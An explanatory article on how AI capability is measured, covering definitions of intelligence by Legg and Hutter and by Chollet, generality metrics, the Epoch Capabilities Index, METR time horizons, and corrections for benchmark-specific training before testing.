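# Measuring how advanced an AI system is by its behaviour, learning curve and transfer to new tasks

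## What "advanced" can mean: skill, breadth or speed of learning

AI evaluation research tries to measure what an AI system can do, so that people can compare it with other systems, earlier versions of itself or humans. It relies mostly on behaviour, because nobody can yet tell how capable a modern AI model is by inspecting its weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. Evaluators can measure how well a system does on a fixed set of tasks, how fast it improves at a task it is still learning, or how much training on one task helps it with another.

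Suppose a delivery firm has to rank two new drivers. A test drive in a van measures their skill, meaning how well each performs a given task at a given moment. If the firm repeats the test after every ten hours of practice and plots the scores, it gets a learning curve, from which it can estimate learning efficiency, the amount of skill each driver gains per hour of experience. Then it moves both drivers to a lorry. Any change in their lorry driving that comes from the van practice is transfer, with the van as the source task and the lorry as the target task. To measure transfer, the firm needs a control condition, in which the same learner drives the lorry without the van practice. With people it can only approximate this by using similar drivers, but with software it could use an exact copy. Transfer can be negative, since a habit of turning tightly works in a van but can damage a lorry.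 Near transfer is between similar tasks. Far transfer is between very different ones, as it would be if van practice affected someone's bookkeeping.

These measurements can disagree. A driver with twenty years of taxi work wins the van test easily, but her learning curve is almost flat because she started near the maximum score and had little room to improve. This is called a ceiling effect, and a firm would be wrong to take her flat curve as a sign of slow learning.

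In an AI system, "learning" can refer to several processes, and it matters which one a learning curve measures. Pretraining is the first, very large round of training, which gives a model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, and it also changes the weights. In-context learning doesn't change the weights. The model improves within one session because its input contains examples or earlier attempts, and the improvement disappears when the session ends unless other software saves notes. That software is part of the harness, the program that controls the model's input, memory and tools during a test. Two laboratories can therefore test the same weights in different harnesses and get different learning curves.

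Which measurement shows that a system is "advanced" is a question of construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists debated this question first. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) quote an old definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity" and ask whether a young child, who adapts quickly but can do very little, is as intelligent as an adult. They think the puzzle is about time scale. A person may solve a hard problem at once because they have met it before, or eventually by trying everything. In their view, intelligence lies between these extremes and consists of learning as quickly as the problem allows.

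### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter start from the informal idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent, here, is anything that chooses actions. An environment answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how well things are going. Their measure of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

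$V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of slightly less than a millionth.

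Environments must be weighted unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and no uniform distribution over them exists. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

When agents are compared by total reward, their ranking can depend on when the evaluator stops counting. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per step almost immediately, while another averages 0.2 for 80 steps and earns 1.0 per step from then on. After 100 steps the totals are about 90 and 36, but after 1,000 steps they are about 900 and 936. Legg and Hutter did not want a free parameter for this, so they cap the total reward and let each environment determine when reward is available. Early reward counts, so a quick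 learner can outscore a slow one that ends up just as good, and the measure therefore reflects speed of learning as well as skill. It deliberately ignores the computing power an agent uses. Legg and Hutter point out that a rat with human abilities would not seem more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

Specialists score badly on a measure that weights reward across many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, earns a lot of reward in one environment with little weight and almost none elsewhere. It ranks below a crude program that records which actions earned reward after each observation, repeats the best one nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. The crude program ranks higher because almost every environment has some regularity that such a record can exploit.

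Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$, because no program can find $K$ in general. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating $\Upsilon$ by generating environments at random, running the agent in each and weighting the results by program length. The score would still depend on the reference machine, since a different machine gives different weights and can reverse the order of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly capable agents and simple machines, but they have no proof. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, determine nearly the whole score. It is hard to see what success in such simple environments would reveal about a system that people want for writing software.

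### How to buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) criticizes a more common practice, ranking systems by their skill at particular tasks such as board games and video games. This works fairly well for people. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and a person who can learn chess can presumably learn other things. The inference fails for machines because their developers can produce skill at a task without a general ability to learn, either by building in the knowledge, as Deep Blue's makers did, or by using large amounts of training data.

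Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that stores situations together with the right action for each. When a new situation comes up, the program uses the action for the nearest stored one. It barely generalises, but with unlimited samples of a video game it will play the game well. His real example is OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, which beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, players well below champion level found reliable ways to win within days. Chollet also judged that deep-learning systems in general could cope only with situations close to their training data. That judgement was about the systems of 2019 and should not be applied to those of 2026. His point that enough training data can produce skill without much generalisation does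 not depend on it.

His alternative is to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Lightly simplified, the formula for a system's intelligence over a chosen scope of tasks is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \cdot \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

The formula divides generalisation difficulty by priors plus experience and averages the result over tasks. For each task $T$, the evaluator sets a skill level $\theta_T$ that counts as solving it and a value $\omega_T$ for reaching that level. $C$ is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and $p_C$ is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to the required level, so a system that reaches it half the time loses about half the credit.

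The terms of the fraction are all relative to the shortest program that solves the task at the required level. Priors, $P$, are the share of that program which the system's initial state already supplies. Experience, $E$, is the relevant and new information that the system receives at each step of training, added up and divided by the length of the same program. Generalisation difficulty, $GD$, is the share still missing for someone who has both the initial system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. (Chollet's prose has this the wrong way round, as the share that the training solution "explains". His formula gives the unexplained share, and so does his remark that the difficulty is zero when the training solution already suffices.)

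Suppose a task's shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. One system starts with 200 of those bits, takes in 300 from training and has to generalise across the remaining 500, so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. Another starts with 600 bits, takes in 300 and has a gap of only 100, so its fraction is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. Both solve the task, but built-in knowledge lowers the second system's fraction in two ways, because it makes the denominator larger and leaves less to generalise. Experience counts only while the system is still learning from it. If a fast learner absorbs everything in the first ten steps of a hundred-step course, the other ninety don't count, whereas all hundred count for a slow learner that needs them.

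The formula is useless as a practical method, and Chollet does not offer it as one. Its program lengths are as uncomputable as Legg and Hutter's $K$. Even a rough estimate would require the shortest program for the task, which nobody has in any form for a task like drafting a contract, and a full inventory of what the system knew at the start. For a pretrained language model, the inventory is probably the harder of the two to obtain, because the relevant prior knowledge is whatever in its enormous training text bears on the task. Chollet concedes that fully quantifying priors is impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks both can learn, at a skill level both can reach, and counting the experience each one needs.

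His own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), puts part of this into practice. Each puzzle uses coloured grids and has its own rule, which the solver must infer from about three worked examples. The puzzles assume little beyond basic ideas of objects, number and geometry. (Its descendant ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games instead.) But an ARC score is still the share of puzzles solved, so it measures skill, and it can indicate learning efficiency only as long as developers cannot prepare their systems for the test.

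Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues argue in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that a proper test of an adaptive system has to measure how it adapts: how fast it learns, how much it retains, what transfers, and how badly new learning interferes with old. They find it surprising that most proposals since the Turing test take only one measurement at one point in time. In their notation, $P(X, A, K)$ is the performance on task $X$ of a system $A$ that has knowledge $K$. A fixed test gives one value of this function. As $K$ grows through practice on $X$, the values trace out a learning curve. Transfer is the difference in performance on $X$ between a system that has practised some other task and a copy that has not. For a language model, $K$ has to include the pretrained weights, the contents of the current session and any notes that the harness keeps, so two tests that differ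 in any of these are testing the model with different $K$.

Bieger and colleagues also think the search for one standard battery is futile. They want a theory of tasks precise enough to describe how two tasks differ in size, difficulty and content, and they acknowledge that it does not exist yet. This gap matters because an average learning rate over tasks of very different sizes means little without some correction for size.

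### Breadth is a separate matter from ability

A system might also be advanced because it is good at many things. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, shows why this breadth needs a careful definition. If a general system is one with similar results across a wide range of tasks, then a system that fails at everything is completely general. The variance of the scores is also of limited use as a measure of generality, because it depends on their scale. The scores 6, 6, 4, 6 vary more than 3, 3, 2, 3, although they are the same scores doubled. When every task is pass or fail, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate, so it adds no information to the average.

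One way out is to sort the tasks by difficulty first. Let $\psi(h)$ be the system's success rate on tasks of difficulty $h$. Its capability is the area under that curve, $\Psi = \int \psi(h)\,dh$, which is roughly how far up the scale of difficulty it gets. Its generality is high when the curve drops cleanly, and the quantity that captures this is the spread,

$$S = \sqrt{\,2\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2\,}$$

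with generality equal to $1/S$. The spread is zero for a system that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond. Compare a system that solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none above it with one that solves half the tasks at every level from 0 to 8. Both have a capability of 4. The spread is 0 for the former and 4 for the latter, and a user would notice the difference, because the latter can fail at something trivial right after succeeding at something hard. A plain average over the whole range is 50% for both.

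All of this depends on a sound difficulty scale. An evaluator can estimate difficulty from properties of the task, such as the number of steps, or from how often other test-takers fail. Neither method is neutral between humans and machines, because different tasks are hard for each.

### Is "intelligence" the right target at all?

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that AI evaluation should focus on generality rather than intelligence. It identifies three assumptions behind tests of intelligence: that we want systems which do well across many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and that a real inner property called intelligence produces the performance. The paper argues that evaluation needs only the first. Part of the evidence is that models with higher scores on ARC do not reliably win more votes on LMArena, a site where users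 choose between models' answers, or do better on three benchmarks of more practical tasks.

The weak correlation between ARC scores and votes on answers is awkward for ARC, because Chollet requires a benchmark of intelligence to predict success on real-world tasks. It does not show that ARC measures nothing, since votes depend on style as well as competence and Chollet never equated learning efficiency with current skill. The natural follow-up would be to compare ARC scores with how fast models learn new practical tasks, which Dhar and colleagues did not do.

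Their replacement has problems too. They define generality as average performance over the tasks a system will meet, and later as the inverse of spread, which is a different quantity. Their formula for spread, unlike the one above, measures how widely the difficulties of the solved tasks vary around their own average. Contrary to what they intend, a system that solves only tasks between difficulty 3 and 4 then gets a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves everything from 0 to 4 gets about 0.43.

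They also argue that averaging over $n$ independent tasks cuts the error of the estimate by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ compared with a single task. Using many tasks is good advice, but their final bound treats extra questions within a task as if they were as good as extra tasks. Differences between tasks average out only when the evaluator adds tasks, so 50 tasks with 20 questions each will usually give a better estimate of breadth than two tasks with 500 each.

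Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, takes the opposite view of the word, arguing that people will go on comparing humans with machines, so "more intelligent" should mean the same thing for both. Chen borrows a standard from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a definition of a vague concept is never right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory, depending on whether it is close to ordinary usage, exact, scientifically fruitful and simple. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. Chollet also says that his definition is not the one true one. On this view, much of the disagreement is about which concept is most useful, and researchers can leave the word undefined as long as they are clear about what quantity they are measuring.

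The dispute over using humans as the standard matters more in practice. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers play far better. Goldfeder and colleagues sort existing definitions by whether a system must be able to do tasks or to learn them, and by which tasks count. OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is about doing tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer a definition based on learning, and propose measuring how fast a system acquires new skills, both at human tasks and at useful tasks that no human can do.

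Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has argued that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Chollet would mostly agree with them. He notes that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. Unlike Goldfeder and colleagues, he concludes that one must pick a scope of tasks, and that for human-like intelligence these should be human tasks.

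Goldfeder and colleagues' case against Legg and Hutter is weaker. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats any other on average over all problems. As Hernández-Orallo explains, the theorem requires every possible outcome to be equally likely. Legg and Hutter use very unequal weights, so some agents can do better on average than others, and an agent can score high without being competent at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal also depends more on comparison with humans than they suggest, since their ideal system has to exceed humans at any task humans can do. They object that tests of skill need an endless list of tasks, but a test of learning speed has to choose its tasks from the same list.

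### What this means for choosing a measurement

Someone who needs a system for one known job should measure skill at that job. Chollet himself calls this perfectly appropriate when the task is the end goal. The test should cover the situations that come up in the job, but it doesn't matter whether the developer achieved the skill by training on a lot of data.

To measure how well a system handles a broad range of existing work, the evaluator needs a sample of many tasks from that range, difficulty ratings that do not depend on the system under test, and preferably the whole curve of success against difficulty, not only the mean. Legg and Hutter's formula illustrates a problem with every overall score, including indices that merge many benchmarks into one number. All such scores use weights, and the choice of weights can determine which system ranks first.

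If the work a system will do is not yet known, its skill on today's tasks is indirect evidence, and there is a case for running learning-curve and transfer experiments. These take more work, because one test becomes a series of tests plus a control condition. They also require decisions that a fixed test does not: what level of skill counts as success, what the unit of experience is (examples, attempts, hours or computing power) and, above all, when to start counting. Chollet and Goldfeder's group both discuss learning but differ on this last point. Chollet includes whatever relevant knowledge a model gained from pretraining in the denominator of its score, which lowers the score. Goldfeder and colleagues regard broad pretraining as a promising route to fast adaptation, and they start measuring when the new task arrives. A language model that masters an unfamiliar task from five examples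 could therefore be an excellent learner by their measure and a mediocre one by Chollet's, even if both agree on everything it did.

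## Scoring behaviour on fixed tasks and correcting for practice

The most direct way to judge a system is to give it a fixed set of tasks and count how many it gets right. Researchers call such a set, together with its scoring rule, a benchmark. Any one benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, but only 1% of a mock version of the AIME, a competition for strong American school pupils. Evaluators can therefore learn little from GSM8K about how GPT-4 compares with better models, or from the mock AIME about how it compares with worse ones. Less than two and a half years later, GPT-5 solved 87% of the mock AIME. To compare models over such a span, evaluators have to combine many benchmarks into one scale.

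### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind Epoch's index. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.2, a model with capability 130 scores about 12%, a model at 150 about 88%, and a model at 170 almost 100%.

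A program estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together by minimising the sum of the squared differences between predicted and real scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. If Llama 2-7B has only a GSM8K score and GPT-5 only a mock AIME score, models such as GPT-4 that have scores on both connect them.

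The data do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale for its public index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method resembles item response theory, which exam boards use to place pupils and questions on one scale, but it uses averages over whole benchmarks because results on single questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both makes it count roughly twice.

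In November 2026 the newsletter *The Epoch Brief* gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days. According to Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. Small leads mean little because the uncertainty ranges overlap. In Epoch's figures from summer 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 (158.9 to 164.7). Epoch also refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it.

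### METR's time horizon

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture. Its time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs for it, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR has people do the tasks and records how long they take, runs the model on the same tasks, and then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta_m\,(\log_2 h_m - \log_2 t)\big)$$

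Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h_m$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta_m$ is how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. The formula has the same shape as Epoch's, but human time replaces the estimated difficulty, so a task's difficulty doesn't depend on which other models have failed at it. A model with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.7 succeeds at about 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

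*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. These two horizons alone imply a doubling time closer to 4.2 months, but that estimate is rough because METR measured the later horizon on new and harder tasks.

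A 27-hour horizon means that a model has an estimated 50% chance of success on tasks that take a human 27 hours. The model itself may finish in twenty minutes. The estimate applies to METR's tasks, which are mostly about software. Few employers would accept a 50% success rate, and with the slope in the example above, the same model's horizon at 80% reliability would be just under seven hours. Human time is also only a rough measure of difficulty, since copying out a long list takes a person hours but is trivial for a program.

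### What a distance on these scales means

Epoch describes its scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. This follows from the logistic formula, in which equal gains in points multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by the same factor. With a slope of 0.2, ten points multiply that ratio by about seven, whether they take a model from 27% to 73% in the middle of a benchmark or from 95% to 99.3% near the top. But no single benchmark measures both the bottom and the top of the index, so there is no direct way to check that ten points at one end equal ten at the other. That claim depends on assuming that the same curve fits every benchmark. Ho and colleagues also suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

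One remedy is to translate index points into hours. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's horizon, and it explained 85% of the variation. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. The fitted line puts GPT-5 at about three hours, so at that rate a model 24 points higher should be at about 84 hours, three times METR's best reading for a public model in November 2026. METR's tasks have changed, and its best reading may belong to a model with a lower index score, but the mismatch is large enough that I would not trust the conversion outside the period in which Epoch estimated it.

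Index points also do not measure usefulness at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Changes of pace are easier to interpret than levels, since they don't depend on the size of the unit. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 of their units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. This comparison still needs care, because their detection method reported an acceleration 38% of the time when they ran it on simulated data that had none.

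### Why scores rise together

A single index can work only because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, Ho and colleagues' formula explains 71% of the variation in scores on average, using one capability number per model. This could mean that the number measures one underlying ability, as some psychologists have concluded about human intelligence from the correlations between mental tests.

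The correlations are limited evidence of a single underlying ability, because separate abilities can improve together. Among children aged five to fifteen, for example, vocabulary, height and running speed all increase with age, so one common factor would explain most of the differences between children without being a single ability. More pretraining compute could similarly improve many separate skills in language models at once. A common factor does show that a few scores can predict the others well, at least for models and benchmarks like those in the sample.

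The sample matters because a factor that explains most of the differences among very different models can explain little among similar ones, just as age explains little within one school class. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares two models at the top of the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A firm that chose a model for programming by its overall score would have picked the weaker one. Ho and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern, with Claude models doing better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

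### Unequal practice

Some of these differences may come from how much each model has practised for the test. A learner driver who spends weeks on parallel parking because examiners always ask for it isn't cheating, as she would be if she had memorised the exact test route, but her result will still overstate her skill relative to someone who has not practised this way. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025; first posted in 2024) studies the advantage that models get from this kind of practice. Developers may, for instance, add question-and-answer material to the pretraining text or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark results. The paper distinguishes this from leaking the test questions themselves and treats it as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

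The study compared 56 base models, which have not had the later training that turns models into assistants. They ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The study split them into models from before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

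Then they fine-tuned every model on the same material before testing it again. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. Both leads shrank to half a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models gained far more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

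This could still be a coincidence, so the researchers tried to produce the effect on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the same kinds of task, and the copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When they trained both the copies and the originals further, the gap disappeared again.

They also changed the format of the questions. In a cloze format, the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing the model a list of options. The table shows newer models' lead over older ones in percentage points. ARC Challenge is a school science test, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

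| Benchmark | Cloze format | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but there is little sign that they knew more. Memorised test questions are a poor explanation for their lead on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, because it appears only when the format changes.

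The extra training also changed how whole model families ranked. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, while every model in the Pythia family, whose training text probably contained little test-like material, did no better than guessing on MMLU. Afterwards, all three families improved with compute along nearly the same line. The apparent progress since November 2023 in what models achieve with a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Newer models may still be better because their developers used more compute to train them.

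### Giving every model the same training first

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this correction into a general method. They fine-tuned each of 61 open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, separately for each of 24 benchmarks, giving 1,464 trained models. For each one, they made five passes through the benchmark's training examples at each of three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions.

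They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two maths benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so even tests of supposedly the same skill had disagreed a good deal before.

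Zhang and colleagues found that ranking models by how well they predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning gave an order close to their benchmark ranking after it (a tau of 0.78). Heavy fine-tuning therefore seems to have revealed an existing order rather than created the agreement by making the models alike. However, the study excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, and this probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

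The common factor, the combination of scores that best separates the models, also became stronger, explaining 70% of the variation before training and 86% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single factor dominates a model's potential. But that factor rises with pretraining compute, and their models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the factor may largely be the equivalent of the children's age.

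The method needs suitable training examples, which many benchmarks lack, and the choice of examples affects the score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small maths model on four different sets of 1,000 examples, and its score on the benchmark MATH500 varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

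The training has two stages. First the model practises on a single question with a known answer, mainly to learn the format. Then it works through the benchmark's questions without seeing the correct answers. It answers each question 32 times and is rewarded for answers that match the most common one. Both stages seem necessary. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first on a medical benchmark, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Its answers agreed with each other, as the training rewards, but most were wrong.

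Practising on the test questions without the answers appears to give little unfair advantage. When Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half, the scores on the two halves were nearly the same. Across models from five families, the correlation between the rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, another maths test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91 after practice.

Wang and Heckel then compared a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The published scores of those versions were 27 points higher on average, but the gap almost vanished after equal practice. Some of that change may be due to the test setup, since the scores before practice come from other people's papers and the scores after it come from Wang and Heckel's own tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the answers of a stronger model, stayed ahead, so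 the method doesn't remove all differences between models. The method relies on voting, which works when many attempts can arrive at the same short answer, so it is unsuitable for tasks such as writing code.

### Potential and present skill

The train-before-test score, taken after models have had equal practice, estimates how good a model can become at a task with a given amount of training. Zhang and colleagues call this the model's potential. The ordinary score is the starting point of a learning curve and the train-before-test score is a later point on the same curve, so the later score reflects how well the model learns as well as what it could already do.

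A score taken after equal practice is only one point on the learning curve, so it can't show whether a model needed 500 examples or 50,000 to get there. "Equal practice" is also slightly misleading, because a model that had already seen a million similar questions has still had more practice in total after every model receives another 100,000. The correction works only if the added training brings every model to the flat part of its curve, where earlier practice no longer makes much difference.

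Correcting for practice hides something that matters to people who will use a model unchanged. If a developer has trained a model to follow instructions or solve maths problems, its customers benefit from that training, but the correction removes this advantage from the score. Zhang and colleagues agree that direct tests are the way to judge whether a model is ready to use.

Even so, public benchmark scores may mislead such users. A lead that depends on the multiple-choice format doesn't help someone who never asks multiple-choice questions, and the two maths benchmarks ranked the models differently. A firm that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents, by contrast, needs to know the model's potential, because fine-tuning will remove some of the differences between models that a direct test shows.

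The correction is mostly unavailable for the strongest models. Some companies don't let outsiders easily fine-tune their models, and the experiments above used open models that are far weaker than the leaders of late 2026. Epoch's index doesn't correct for practice either. Epoch acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open models do so more aggressively. It is unknown how much of the difference between two leading models comes from practice.

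### Why a low score does not prove inability

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what she says on a particular occasion, when she may be tired or distracted. The same distinction applies to tests of AI. A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability, but also because it doesn't recognise the format, puts its answer where the scoring program doesn't read it, or runs in a harness without a tool it needs.

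In Wang and Heckel's results, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from a published score of 0.6% on MATH500 to 40.5% after their two-stage practice. It can't have learned mathematics from the practice, because it received the correct answer to only one example question, and the voting stage mostly makes a model more consistent at what it can already do some of the time. The 0.6% was therefore far too low as a measure of its mathematical ability. On a benchmark of hospital diagnoses, Google's Gemma-3-1B went from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. Two Qwen3 models reached about the accuracy of human doctors when they received all the clinical information at once.

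A high score is easier to interpret than a low one. If the questions were new to the model and too hard to guess, the model must have been able to solve them, at least under those conditions. A low score supports a claim of inability only as far as the evaluator has ruled out other explanations. Giving the model very easy questions in the same format is a quick check, since a model that fails those too has probably misunderstood what to do. Trying a second format and allowing some practice are stronger checks. If the score stays low after all of them, inability is the most likely explanation, though a better prompt or longer training could still show that the model can do the task.

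## Recording a learning curve and turning it into numbers

Because a single score cannot show how quickly a model learned, the evaluator has to record a whole learning curve. That is expensive, so developers want an early measurement that predicts how well a model will perform after training.

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, is a poor guide to which models of the same size will do best after fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, made 50 variants of a language model with one billion parameters, which differed in their training text or in how they learned from it. They fine-tuned each variant on several tasks and checked how well early measurements predicted the better model in each of the 1,225 possible pairs. Perplexity was wrong more than 60% of the time, which is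 worse than chance. The most reliable few-shot test, which puts some solved examples in the input, was still wrong for 23% to 30% of pairs. Text prediction did rank models well in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, but those models differed greatly in size, which apparently makes them easier to tell apart by perplexity.

### Decisions before the first test

Every system must be able to learn the task to some extent, and none can have mastered it already. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, invented languages for this purpose. Each language is a set of rules that generates strings of symbols, such as digits, and the model has to learn the rules from examples. No model can have seen these languages before, but a model may already know the symbols. When they kept the grammar and replaced the digits with symbols that are very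 rare in pretraining text, the model they tested learned much less well from examples in its input. Its learning curve therefore partly reflected how familiar the symbols were.

An evaluator can measure experience in examples, training steps, tokens (words or pieces of words), actions or computation. If a large model needs half as many examples as a small one but ten times as much computation for each, it learns twice as efficiently per example but uses five times as much computation overall. A game-playing system that thinks for a long time before every move may look efficient if the evaluator counts moves but wasteful if the evaluator counts tokens.

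The choice of performance scale also affects comparisons. If model C improves from 50% to 60% correct and model D from 90% to 95%, C gains twice as many points, but D removes half of its errors while C removes only a fifth. Many researchers plot loss instead, which is the average negative log probability the model assigns to the correct answer, because it changes more smoothly than accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues argue that raw loss is not comparable between models, since it also depends on their vocabularies and earlier training. In their experiments, loss also fell on strings that broke the rules in one place, so a falling loss did not prove that a model had learned the rules. They therefore scored each model by the probability that a random valid string gets a lower loss than a random string with one error. This score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

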